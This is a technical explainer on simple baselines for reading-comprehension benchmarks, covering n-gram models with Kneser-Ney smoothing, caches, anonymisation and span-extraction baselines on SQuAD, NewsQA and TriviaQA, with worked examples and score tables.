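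Other benchmark designers measure the overlap directly. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests whether a model remembers an earlier constraint when a later message, the trigger, makes it relevant. Its overlap check removes stop words and words of fewer than four letters from both texts, then computes the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. By this measure, "X gave Ben a kite" and "Ann gave Ben the kite" score 1, the maximum, because only "gave" and "kite" remain in each. Three of the benchmark's task types score 0.005 or less, and in over 94% of their items the constraint and the trigger share no content words. In the coding tasks this holds for only 58% of items, since both texts tend to mention the same technical terms. A fifth type has high overlap and serves as a control.

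A low coefficient means that the texts share few words for a matching baseline to use. They can still contain related words, such as "plane" and "airport", so *TriggerBench* also compares the texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

*IdioLink* (2026) tests whether search systems can find sentences by the meaning of an idiom instead of its wording. Its matching baseline is BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results. Like the sliding window, BM25 rewards shared words and gives rare ones more weight, but it also limits the credit for repeating a word and adjusts for document length. *IdioLink* runs it once with the whole sentence as the query and once with only the idiom, which keeps the other words in the sentence from affecting the match.

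## Baselines that predict the missing word with an n-gram model

Word distance does badly on prepositions, which depend mostly on the words right next to the gap. An n-gram language model uses only those words. It estimates how likely each candidate is to occur among them, based on counts from a training text. It doesn't use the passage, so its score shows how well a system can do from the wording of the question alone.

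### From counts to probabilities

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a bigram has two words and a 5-gram has five. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. For bigrams, the simplest estimate is

P(w | v) = C(v w) / C(v),

where C(v w) is the number of times the word w follows the word v in the training text, and C(v) is the number of times v occurs. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, illustrate this with a training text of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so P(am | I) = 2/3.

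The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. Markers at the start and end of each sentence count as words too, so that the first word has something to follow. Programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because the product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to store.

The simple estimate assigns zero probability to any word pair missing from the training text. "Sam" never follows "I" in the three sentences, so P(Sam | I) = 0, and every sentence containing "I Sam" also has a probability of zero. On a cloze test, all ten candidates can get zero, which leaves the model unable to rank them. A larger training text only partly solves this, because people keep producing new word sequences and most five-word sequences are rare.

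Smoothing addresses this by moving a little probability from sequences that occur in the training text to those that do not. The crudest version adds one to every count. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, point out that if neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in the training text, adding one makes them equally likely, although "the" is far more common than "thou".

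### Kneser-Ney smoothing

Kneser-Ney smoothing is the usual choice for n-gram baselines. It subtracts a fixed discount, d, from every count above zero and shares out the probability this frees:

P(w | v) = max(C(v w) − d, 0) / C(v) + λ(v) × Pcont(w).

The weight λ(v) is the probability freed, which is d times the number of different words that follow v, divided by C(v). The continuation probability Pcont(w) is the number of different words that come before w, divided by the number of different bigrams in the training text.

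A discount of about 0.75 works well for bigrams. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Kneser-Ney Smoothing*, cite bigram counts from two 22-million-word samples of newswire. Bigrams that occurred four times in one sample occurred 3.23 times on average in the other, and those that occurred nine times occurred 8.26 times. The difference is close to 0.75 for every count from two to nine.

They explain the continuation probability with the sentence "I can't see without my reading ___". In newswire, "Kong" may be more common than "glasses", so distributing the freed probability by word frequency alone would favour "Kong". But "Kong" occurs almost only after "Hong", while "glasses" follows many different words, so it is more likely to follow a new one.

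The three training sentences contain 15 different bigrams. Two different words follow "I", so with d = 0.75 the weight λ(I) is 0.75 × 2 / 3 = 0.5. The probabilities of some words after "I" are then:

| Next word | Count after "I" | Without smoothing | With Kneser-Ney smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| am | 2 | 0.667 | 1.25/3 + 0.5 × 1/15 = 0.450 |
| do | 1 | 0.333 | 0.25/3 + 0.5 × 1/15 = 0.117 |
| Sam | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 2/15 = 0.067 |
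| ham | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 1/15 = 0.033 |

"Sam" gets twice the probability of "ham" because it follows two different words in the training text ("am" and the start marker), while "ham" follows only one.

A 5-gram model applies the same formula repeatedly. It discounts the counts of five-word sequences and gives the freed probability to a four-word model, which does the same with a three-word model, and so on down to single words. Only the five-word model uses ordinary counts; the others count how many different words come before a sequence. Most software uses a variant with separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more. *Handling Massive N-Gram Datasets Efficiently* (Pibiri and Venturini, 2018) calls this variant the de facto standard and lists KenLM, the free toolkit that Hill and colleagues used, among the programs that support it.

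Sequences of five words are usually long enough for an n-gram model. In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, Goodman (2001) tried sequences of up to 20 words on business news and found that the gains levelled off at five to seven. Hill and colleagues also got their best validation results with five.

### Scoring the whole sentence

An n-gram model predicts each word from the ones just before it, but a gap usually has words on both sides. The baseline therefore inserts each candidate into the gap, computes the probability of the complete sentence, and picks the candidate whose sentence is most probable.

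The words after the gap can reverse the choice. Jurafsky and Martin print bigram probabilities from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. For the gap in "I want ___ food", two possible candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Probability after "want" | Probability of "food" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| to | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese | 0.0065 | 0.52 | 0.0034 |

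"To" is a hundred times more likely than "Chinese" when the program uses only the word before the gap. When it also uses the word after the gap, "food", it picks "Chinese", because "food" never follows "to" in these sentences. Smoothing would replace the zero for "to food" with a small number, probably too small to change the result.

The candidate affects only its own probability and those of the next n − 1 words. All other factors are the same for every candidate, so they cancel out. A 5-gram model therefore uses only the four words on each side of the gap, although sentences in the Children's Book Test average about 29 words.

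This doesn't help with the toy question, "X gave Ben a kite", because Ann, Ben and Cara are all plausible givers of kites. If the three names are equally common in the training text and appear in similar contexts, the model can do no better than chance.

### Adding a cache

A cache gives the model some information about the passage. As Goodman puts it, someone who uses a word is likely to use it again. Hill and colleagues built the simplest kind, which mixes the n-gram probability with the word's frequency in the passage:

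P(w) = (1 − μ) × Pngram(w) + μ × Cpassage(w) / N.

Here Pngram(w) is the model's usual probability for w after the preceding words, Cpassage(w) is the number of times w occurs in the passage, and N is the passage's length in words. The weight μ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the n-gram model gives each of the three names a probability of 0.001 at the start of the toy question, and μ is 0.1. Ben occurs three times in the eleven-word passage, so his probability becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 3/11, or about 0.028. Ann and Cara occur once each, so their probabilities become about 0.010. The cache therefore breaks the three-way tie in favor of Ben, the same wrong answer that the maximum-frequency rule gives.

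A cache can also count pairs of words. In the toy passage, each of the three names starts one sentence, so starting a sentence doesn't favor any of them. Only Ann is followed by "gave", so a bigram cache would choose Ann. Goodman found that, on business news, a cache of three-word sequences improved predictions almost twice as much as a cache of single words. Hill and colleagues tested only single words, so their results may understate what a cache can do.

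### Scores on the Children's Book Test

The table compares the 5-gram model with the people whom Hill and colleagues tested. Chance is 10% throughout.

| Method | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 39.0% | 54.4% | 77.8% | 76.8% |
| 5-gram model with cache | 43.9% | 57.7% | 77.2% | 67.9% |
| People, sentence with the gap only | 52.0% | 64.4% | 71.6% | 67.6% |
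| People, with the 20 earlier sentences | 81.6% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 70.8% |

For verbs and prepositions, the plain 5-gram model scores about twice as high as the best counting or matching baseline. For names, it only equals the word-distance baseline, at 39.8%. That is still nearly four times chance, though the model has no access to the story, partly because neighbouring words can rule out many candidates. In the question about Mr. Baxter, for example, "Mr." ruled out eight of the ten. The score for names also depends heavily on the choice of books. The same model got 48.1% on the validation questions, which come from five other books.

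The cache helps predict names because many character names in a new story are rare or missing in the training text. The n-gram model gives them all tiny probabilities, so even a small contribution from the passage determines which name ranks highest. This helps because the most frequent name in the passage is correct a third of the time. The cache improves predictions of common nouns for similar reasons.

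For prepositions, the cache overrides good evidence from the n-gram model. Suppose the model gives "from" a probability of 0.010 at a gap and "of" 0.005, and that "from" occurs once in a passage of 445 words and "of" 12 times. With μ = 0.2, "from" ends up at 0.0084 and "of" at 0.0094, so "of" ranks higher although it fits the gap less well. The cache also weakens the evidence from the words after the gap, because it adds the same amount to their probabilities whichever candidate comes before them. Verbs lose only 0.6 points, perhaps because most verbs occur too seldom in a passage for the cache to add much.

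The loss on prepositions is avoidable. The validation questions showed the same drop of about ten points, so anyone tuning the cache weight μ for prepositions alone would have set it to zero, which turns the cache off. A baseline's cache weight should be tuned separately for each word class, or the baseline should at least be run both with and without the cache. The floor for each class is then the better of the two scores: 43.9% for names, 57.7% for nouns, 77.8% for verbs and 76.8% for prepositions.

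On prepositions, the 5-gram model beats people who had read the 20 earlier sentences by six points, and people who saw only the sentence with the missing word by nine. The human scores come from 15 native speakers who answered a tenth of the test questions, or roughly 250 per class in each condition, so they have a margin of error of about six points either way. Chance could just about explain the six-point lead, but it is less likely to explain the nine-point lead.

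The model leads on the preposition questions without having seen the story, so these questions are almost no test of whether a system has followed the passage, although a human score of 71% makes them look difficult. Hill and colleagues suspect that several prepositions may fit a gap. If so, the task is to guess which one the author used, and counts of similar phrases are good evidence for that. The verb questions have a milder form of the problem. The model scores 77.8% on them, against 71.6% for people who see only the sentence. Hill and colleagues suggest that the model is better attuned to the verbs of children's books, while people draw on all the other kinds of language they know. They add that the comparison might have been fairer if their volunteers had read the 98 training books first. With the full context, people reach 82.8%, so the story does help with verbs, but they lead the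 model by only about five points, compared with 38 for names.

Hill and colleagues' best network on names was a memory network, which stores a five-word window around every mention of a candidate in the passage and compares these windows with the words around the gap. It scored 66.6% on names, 23 points above the floor. It scored 69.0% on verbs and 70.3% on prepositions, both well below a 5-gram model that did not use the passage. A recurrent neural language model given only the sentence with the gap beat the 5-gram model by less than four points on names, verbs and prepositions, and scored slightly below it on common nouns.

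### Anonymisation

An n-gram model can answer some questions without the article, using word sequences that are common in its training text. Hermann and colleagues give three examples made from *Daily Mail* headlines: "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X", "Could Saccharin help beat X?" and "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?". A model trained on the newspaper would answer "cancer" each time, because the *Daily Mail* reports people beating cancer more often than anything else.

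They anonymised their news questions to prevent this. Their software replaces names with markers such as "ent193" and shuffles the markers every time it loads a question.

The shuffling is essential because if "ent193" always stood for cancer, a model could learn that the marker tends to follow "beat breast", just as it could with the word "cancer". With shuffled markers, each is equally likely to follow "beat breast", so an n-gram model trained on such text can do no better than guess among them.

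Anonymisation only removes knowledge about names. A program can still count markers and measure the distances between words, and one that uses word distance gets about half of the CNN questions right. Hermann and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that scores on their questions measure reading comprehension.

To measure how anonymisation would affect their own test, Hill and colleagues replaced every mention of the ten candidates with markers in the training, validation and test questions, and retrained the memory network.

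| Memory network | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 66.6% | 63.0% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| Markers | 58.1% | 47.3% | 47.4% | 52.2% |
| Points lost | 8.5 | 15.7 | 21.6 | 18.1 |

Replacing words with markers does the least harm when the words are names. A reader can still follow a story in which a marker replaces "Esther", because following it depends on what the character does, not on her name. The 8.5 points roughly measure how much the network gained from the names themselves, for instance by recognising that "Esther" cannot follow "Mr.".

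The larger losses for verbs and prepositions are harder to interpret because they combine two effects. Replacing "ate" or "under" with a marker stops a model from using common word combinations as a shortcut, but it also removes the word's meaning, which any reader would need. Anonymisation suits questions about names but would be a poor way to repair the preposition questions.

### Counts over trillions of words

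The 5-gram model for the Children's Book Test used a few million words of text. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built an index that counts sequences of any length in collections totalling 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

A table of all sequences would be far too large, so the program uses a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. In the toy passage, the three positions where "Ben" occurs end up next to each other in the list. To count a sequence, the program only has to find its first and last entries. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the sequence is.

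To predict the next token, the program finds the longest run of words just before it that occurs anywhere in the collection and checks what followed there. On ordinary documents, with counts from 360 billion tokens, this method gave the actual next token a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. The method's figure rose above 75% when the matching run was at least 15 tokens long. It was good at finishing long words and stock phrases such as "born in", but poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next.

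Before the test, Liu and colleagues removed documents that overlapped too much with the test documents, so that the program couldn't find the test document and copy the next word. Such overlap matters for any cloze test made from published text. The Children's Book Test uses books that are free online, and an index of the web probably contains many of them. An unbounded n-gram model could then fill in both verbs and names by looking up the sentence, and its score would measure how much of the test was in the training text rather than how easy the questions are.

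Counts on this scale also let researchers compare a neural language model with the statistics of its training text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) did this in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* for more than 1,400 training checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used sentences that did not occur in the training data. A word's frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the surrounding words together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. As training went on, the models' predictions came to resemble those of longer n-grams.

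The 98% is a maximum, and much of that variation is the large difference between common and rare words. In a cloze test, the few candidate words may be about equally common, so the remaining variation can determine the answer. Still, the result is a good reason to run an n-gram baseline on any test that a language model answers by comparing probabilities.

### A 5-gram floor in 33 languages

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, October 2026) shows how informative an n-gram baseline can be, although the benchmark tests grammar rather than reading. It contains 12,866 pairs of sentences in 33 languages. Each pair includes a word such as "anymore", which normally needs a negation or something similar. In standard English, "She does not drink milk anymore" is grammatical, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so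 chance is 50%.

They trained a separate 5-gram model for each language with KenLM, on 1 GB of text for English and a comparable amount for nearly all the others. The average score was 63.2%, compared with 97.9% for the best neural model, Gemma-3-27B. But the floor varied enormously between languages:

| Language | Pairs | 5-gram model | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 400 | 89.5% | 95.0% |
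| Lithuanian | 46 | 89.1% | 97.8% |
| English | 212 | 62.3% | 99.1% |
| Hindi | 107 | 48.6% | 98.1% |
| Romanian | 246 | 45.1% | 95.5% |
| Turkish | 813 | 40.7% | 97.8% |
| Persian | 449 | 34.1% | 99.1% |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 43 | 32.6% | 97.7% |

The high Finnish and Lithuanian scores come from the way the pairs were made. In most languages, the wrong sentence lacks its negation, but in these two it keeps the negation and replaces the right word with an unsuitable one. This combination is so rare in ordinary text that local counts are enough to identify the wrong sentence. Gemma's 95.0% in Finnish is therefore only 5.5 points above the floor, while its 95.5% in Romanian is 50 points above.

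Five languages fall below 50%. Hindi and Romanian are close enough to 50% for chance to explain the difference, but Turkish and Persian, which mark negation inside the verb, are not. In Turkish, "yaptı" means "did" and "yapmadı" means "did not do". A model that works with whole words treats these as unrelated, so it cannot apply patterns of negation from other verbs. It probably also assigns a higher probability to the positive form because that form is more common, which would explain why it does worse than guessing. Güven and colleagues have no good explanation for Norwegian Bokmål, where the model got 14 of 43 pairs right.

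A test can contain shortcuts even when a baseline scores far below chance. In Persian, a program that always chose the sentence to which the 5-gram model assigned the lower probability would score 65.9%.

Sentence length is another possible bias. Deleting a negation makes the wrong sentence one word shorter, which tends to raise its probability because there are fewer word probabilities to multiply. In the seven languages that have both deletion and replacement pairs, the 5-gram models scored 60.0% when the negation or similar word was deleted and 71.6% when another word replaced it. Length may not explain the whole difference, since replacement may also create odd combinations that are easy to spot. A cloze test with one-word candidates avoids the problem because all the completed sentences are the same length.

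Güven and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the 5-gram model got them right. The multilingual neural models averaged 94.5% on the pairs it got right and 87.7% on those it got wrong. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma model and 2.8 for the largest. This split predicted the neural models' errors better than anything else they examined, including the type of language and the distance between the negation and the word that needs it. The researchers recommend that n-gram baselines become standard for tests of this kind, and note that few benchmarks include them.

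## Baselines for answers that are spans of text

The baselines described so far choose from a list of candidate answers. A span-extraction test does not supply one, so a baseline must first build its own. If the list omits the right answer, the baseline cannot find it, however well it ranks the candidates.

### Counting the spans

In a passage of n words, a span that starts at the first word can end at any of n words, one that starts at the second word can end at any of n − 1, and so on. The total is

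n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1) / 2.

A paragraph of 120 words, about the average length in SQuAD, has 120 × 121 / 2 = 7,260 spans. If only one of them is right, a random guess succeeds 0.014% of the time. Limiting the spans to ten words or fewer leaves 1,155. Limiting them instead to spans within a single sentence leaves 1,500, if the paragraph consists of five sentences of 24 words each.

Many of the wrong spans overlap the right one, so a baseline's F1 can be much higher than its exact-match score.

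### Proposing and ranking candidates

A typical baseline has four steps.

1. Propose candidates. A parser can divide each sentence into constituents, which are groups of words that form a grammatical unit, such as "the kite". Other programs pick out names, dates and numbers, or only noun phrases.
2. Keep the candidates of the type that the question asks for. "Who" asks for a person, "when" for a time and "how many" for a number. After "what" or "which", the next noun often gives the type, as in "what year".
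3. Rank each remaining candidate by how many words the rest of its sentence shares with the question.
4. Return the candidate with the highest rank.

The toy passage, "Ann gave Ben the kite. Ben flew it. Cara watched Ben," has 66 spans but only 13 phrases. For the question "Who gave Ben a kite?", the type filter leaves the three names. Without "Ann", the first sentence shares three words with the question: "gave", "Ben" and "kite". Without "Ben", it shares only two, and the last sentence without "Cara" shares only one, so the baseline returns "Ann".

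### The limit set by the candidate list

Rajpurkar and colleagues used constituents as the candidate answers for their SQuAD baselines. Only 77.3% of the correct answers in the development set were constituents, even ignoring punctuation and articles, so no method that chooses from this list can score much above 77% on exact match. F1 can be higher because a constituent may overlap an answer that is not on the list.

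Narrowing the list of candidate answers lowers the highest accuracy a baseline can reach. Names, dates and numbers make up about 52% of SQuAD's answers, so a baseline that proposes only these must miss almost half the questions. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) instead considers every span of up to ten words. This raises the limit to about 95% on SQuAD but leaves many more wrong candidates to reject. The same rule gives a limit of only about 87% on *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016), a set of questions about CNN articles, where more of the answers are long.

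The highest score that a list of candidate answers allows belongs next to the baseline's score, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the baseline ranked the candidates badly or the list lacked the right answer. Some test makers remove this limit artificially. *Quasar* uses sequences of nouns as the candidates for its trivia questions and adds the right answer if it is missing. This helps a baseline that uses the list, but not a system that marks spans in the text.

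### Baselines on SQuAD

Rajpurkar and colleagues compared four methods, all choosing from the same constituents, with people. These are the scores on the test set:

| Method | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Sliding window | 12.5% | 19.7% |
| Sliding window with distance | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Logistic regression | 40.4% | 51.0% |
| People | 77.0% | 86.8% |

Picking a constituent at random does about 90 times better than picking from 7,260 spans at random would, mostly because there are far fewer constituents.

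The sliding window scores ten times as high as random guessing on exact match, but it is much weaker here than on MCTest, where it got about half the questions right. The baseline first keeps the candidates whose sentences share the most words and word pairs with the question, not counting the candidate itself. It then ranks these with the sliding window. Neither stage uses the type of answer.

Suppose the passage says "On Sunday Ann gave Ben the kite" and the question is again "Who gave Ben a kite?" Removing "Ann", "Sunday" or "On Sunday" leaves all the question's words, so the three candidates tie in the first stage. The sliding window also counts the candidate's own words as matches. If it searches only this sentence, "Ann" and "Sunday" get four matches each and "On Sunday" gets five, so the program answers "On Sunday". Subtracting the distance score does not change the result. In a multiple-choice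 test, finding an option's words near the question's words is evidence for that option, but in span extraction every candidate comes from the passage, so longer candidates simply collect more points. This probably explains much of the low score.

Logistic regression learns a weight for each feature of a candidate, adds up the weights and converts the totals into probabilities. Rajpurkar and colleagues used 180 million features, most of them lexicalised features or dependency-path features. Lexicalised features pair a word in the question with a word in or near the candidate. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the passage contains the phrase "falls under gravity", and pairing "cause" with "under" lets the model learn that "under" can introduce a cause. Dependency-path features describe the grammatical links from a word shared with the question, such as "fall", to the candidate.

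To see which features mattered, Rajpurkar and colleagues removed one group at a time and retrained the model:

| Features removed | F1, development set | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | – |
| Lexicalised features | 45.4% | 5.6 |
| Dependency paths | 46.4% | 4.6 |
| Both of these | 35.8% | 15.2 |
| Frequencies of matching words | 48.1% | 2.9 |
| Parts of speech in the candidate | 49.7% | 1.3 |
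| Any other single group | 50.3% to 50.6% | 0.4 to 0.7 |

Removing lexicalised features and dependency paths together lowers the score by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, so each group partly makes up for the absence of the other. Every dependency path also starts from a matching word, so the small loss from removing the frequencies of matching words does not mean that word matching is unimportant.

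Even without its two main groups of features, the model scores 35.8%, almost 16 points above the sliding window. Its remaining features are mostly counts of shared words, the lengths of spans and sentences, and grammatical labels, some of them combined with the question word. A baseline that accounts for the kind of phrase that usually answers "who" or "when", and for how long answers tend to be, is therefore much stronger than one that only matches words. The full model also memorises much of its training data, since it scores 91.7% on the training questions.

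The harder part of the task is choosing the span within the sentence. The logistic regression found the right sentence 79.3% of the time but matched the answer exactly on only 40% of questions. Trischler and colleagues found the right sentence about as often, 79.4% of the time on SQuAD's development set, without any training. Their program scores each sentence by summing the weights of the words it shares with the question, and words that occur in fewer of the passage's sentences get higher weights. With the common weight log(N/k), where N is the number of sentences and k is the number that contain the word, "Ben" has a weight of 0 in the toy passage because it appears in all three sentences. "Gave" and "kite" have weights of 1.10 each, so the first sentence scores 2.20 and the others score 0.

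The logistic regression's score also varied widely with the type of answer. Its F1 was 72.1% on dates, where paragraphs usually contain few alternatives, but only 46.5% on common noun phrases and 31.2% on verb phrases. People's scores fell much less, from 93.9% on dates to 82.4% on verb phrases.

### Answer type and nearby question words

Weissenborn and colleagues suspected that much of SQuAD could be solved by choosing a span of the right type near important words from the question. For example, one question is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" According to the passage, building took place in many palaces and churches, and a later list of examples ends with "St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)". A program can answer correctly by finding the dates next to the church's name, without connecting the list to the earlier sentence about building as a careful reader would.

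They built a small neural network around this heuristic. For a span from word s to word e, it computes

score(s, e) = type score + context score.

The type score compares the question word, or the noun phrase after "what" or "which", with the words in the span and the five words on either side. The context score depends on how many question words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the span. The network treats text largely as a bag of words, but it beat the logistic regression by five F1 points.

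Their main system, FastQA, replaces the bag of words with a recurrent network, which reads the passage word by word in both directions. It also receives two numbers for each word of the passage. One is 1 if the word occurs in the question and 0 if not. The other is a weighted version that gives more credit to rare words and also recognises related ones. The table shows scores on SQuAD's development set:

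| Model | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| Bag-of-words network | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| Recurrent network without the two numbers | 48.7% | 58.2% |
| The same with only the 0-or-1 number | 62.3% | 71.8% |
| FastQA | 67.8% | 76.3% |

Marking which passage words occur in the question raised F1 by 13.6 points, far more than any other single change. Without these marks, the network processes the passage with no information about the question, because it combines the two only at the end.

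Most competing systems had a layer that compared every word of the question with every word of the passage. FastQA had no such layer, yet it scored an F1 of 77.1% on the official SQuAD test set. BiDAF, a well-known network with such a layer, scored 77.3%, and the best single system on the leaderboard at the end of December 2016 scored 77.9%. When Weissenborn and colleagues added a comparison layer to FastQA, its F1 rose by 1.8 points on SQuAD, to 78.9%, but by only 0.4 points on NewsQA, and the system took about twice as long to run.

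Weissenborn and colleagues also checked some of FastQA's answers by hand. The heuristic could account for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 errors. For example, when asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, FastQA gave the date of the record high, which is also a date near "record" and "Fresno". They concluded that their system, and probably others, had mostly learned the heuristic. The errors are better evidence for this than the correct answers, because a system that fully understood the passage would also usually choose a span of the right type near the question's words. Researchers later showed the same weakness by adding distracting sentences to SQuAD passages.

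However, the heuristic alone does not explain FastQA's score. The bag-of-words network, which follows the heuristic most closely, scores 24 points lower than FastQA on exact match. Some of that gap must come from the difficulty of finding an answer's exact boundaries without word order.

The simple baseline for SQuAD is an F1 of 20% if only methods without training count as simple, and about 56% if the bag-of-words network also counts.

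### Floors on NewsQA and TriviaQA

The people who wrote SQuAD's questions had the paragraph in front of them. For NewsQA, Trischler and colleagues showed the question writers only an article's headline and summary points, so they could match the wording of a sentence in the article only by coincidence if it differed from what they had seen. Other workers then looked for the answers in the full article. The program that found the right sentence for 79.4% of SQuAD's questions found it for only 35.4% of NewsQA's. NewsQA's articles are also much longer, but the program still did far better on SQuAD when Trischler and colleagues joined SQuAD paragraphs into passages of similar length.

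In *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) separated questions from passages even more completely. They took 95,000 questions from quiz websites and then collected Wikipedia articles and web pages that contained the answers. The documents average 2,895 words, and a document of that length contains about 4.2 million spans.

One of the baselines doesn't use the text of the documents. It takes the subjects of the Wikipedia articles supplied with the question, fewer than two on average, and picks one at random, excluding any that the question already names. The right answer is on this list for only 16.3% of questions, and the baseline picks it for 12.7%. A trained classifier ranks Wikipedia titles that occur in sentences sharing a word with the question. The right answer is among these titles for 71.7% of questions, but the classifier chooses it for 22.5%, only about ten points more than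 the random baseline.

The table compares exact-match scores on the three benchmarks, using the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA. The bag-of-words score on SQuAD and the human score on NewsQA come from development sets.

| | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trained baseline | 43.8% (bag of words) | 24.1% (bag of words) | 22.5% (classifier) |
| Larger neural network | 68.4% (FastQA) | 41.9% (FastQA) | 40.3% (BiDAF) |
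| People | 77.0% | 46.5% | 79.7% |

An exact-match score of 40% would be below the floor on SQuAD, close to the human score on NewsQA and about a third of the way from the floor to the human score on TriviaQA. The human scores also measure different things. On NewsQA, people often disagree about the boundaries of an answer, and their F1 of 69.4% is much higher than their exact-match score. On TriviaQA, the person answering was told to skip a question if the documents lacked the necessary facts, so the missing 20% mostly reflects incomplete documents.

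Counting can still work for spans when the passage is a large collection of text that repeats the answer. *Quasar* pairs trivia questions with sentences found by a search engine. Exclusive frequency, which ignores words in the question, got 15.3% of all test questions exactly right, compared with 10.9% for the sliding window and 25.9% for BiDAF. Plain maximum frequency got 1.5%, because the search engine selects sentences that contain the question's words, which makes those words among the most frequent. Exclusive frequency beat the sliding window even though the counting rules could return only single words. All of these heuristics had the benefit of *Quasar*'s completed candidate list.

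### Span benchmarks with current models

All the model scores above date from 2016 and 2017 and are now outdated. Current work mostly uses SQuAD 2.0, which adds over 50,000 questions that a system should decline because the passage does not answer them. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, tested recent models on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, about half of them unanswerable. The table gives exact-match scores, which count declining an unanswerable question as correct. The first row was calculated with simple arithmetic.

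| System | All questions | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining every question | 50.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, not trained on SQuAD | 56.9% | 64.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, not trained on SQuAD | 85.2% | 78.9% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not trained on SQuAD | 86.7% | 84.6% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on SQuAD | 94.2% | 93.9% | 94.6% |

People scored 86.8% on the official test set, so the two large commercial models are near the human score and the trained Llama model is well above it. But a program that declines every question without reading it gets 50.1%, less than seven points below the untrained Llama 3 8B. *Arctic-Extract Technical Report* (Chiliński, Ołtusek and Jaśkowski, 2025) describes an earlier test by the software company Snowflake, in which GPT-5 scored 70.3% and Mistral 7B scored 10.4%. If a similar share of the questions in that test had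 no answer, Mistral 7B did far worse than it would have by declining them all.

Claude Opus 4.6 matches the key on only 79% of answerable questions, but most of its misses seem to be differences of wording or boundaries. Sekharan and colleagues had another language model judge the answers that did not match. It accepted 95% of Claude's when it saw the passage but not the key, and only 36% when it saw the key but not the passage. The judge may be too lenient when it sees the passage, since it also accepted over 90% of Claude's answers to questions that SQuAD marks as unanswerable. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) similarly found, with support from human ratings, that exact match and F1 underestimate how well models do on four other datasets.

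Newer span tests can still be difficult. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) asks systems to mark the passages in research papers that answer a query. A small model trained for the task reached a word-level F1 of 53.6%, while the best large language model reached 48.7%. The large models tended to mark text in irrelevant extracts. Of the 100 extracts, 53 contained nothing to mark. The small model left 60 unmarked, but a large model from Mistral left only 35 unmarked. The test is small, so the five-point lead is uncertain. Since so many extracts contain nothing to mark, a system that never marks anything is an obvious baseline to run here too.

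## Matching the baseline fairly to the task

A baseline sets a useful floor only if it had a fair chance. If it works with less information than the system it is compared with, chooses from a longer list of answers or has an error in its code, its score is too low and the system looks better than it is. A baseline can also get too much help, which makes a good system look ordinary. Five questions catch most of these problems:

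1. Inputs: do the baseline and the system get the same text and instructions?
2. Answers: do they choose from the same list?
3. Tuning: did the researchers put similar effort into adjusting both?
4. Ties: what does the program do when two candidates have the same score?
5. Training text: did both learn from comparable text?

Even a baseline that passes on all five is of no use if the method does not suit the data.

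### A method that suits the data

When Hill and colleagues ran the sliding window on CNN, it got 0.6% of the test questions right, about 19 of 3,198. Picking at random among the 25 or so names in each article would get about 130 right.

The window may score poorly on CNN because it gives extra weight to rare words, although Hill and colleagues do not discuss a reason. A name that occurs once adds 0.69 to its own score, while a name that occurs seven times adds only 0.13. If both are close to the question's words, the rare name scores higher. On CNN the rare name is usually wrong, because the right answer is among the ten most frequent names in 85% of cases. The other 15 or so names account for the remaining 15%, so a method that always chose one of them would be right about 1% of the time, which is close to the window's score.

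This probably isn't the whole explanation. The window should still find the right name when it is the only candidate near the matching words, and that should happen often enough to lift the score above 1%. The program may also have been adapted incorrectly to CNN's format. A score far below chance is a reason to check which candidates the program chose before publishing the result.

Word distance scored 50.9% on the same questions. A researcher who had run only the sliding window would have estimated CNN's headroom at about 74 points instead of 24, so it is safer to run several kinds of baseline.

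### The same inputs

Hermann and colleagues gave their neural networks anonymised news articles but kept the original names in the articles for their parser-based system, because the parser relies on ordinary language. They argued that the names gave this system no significant advantage, since its rules could not use background knowledge about the names.

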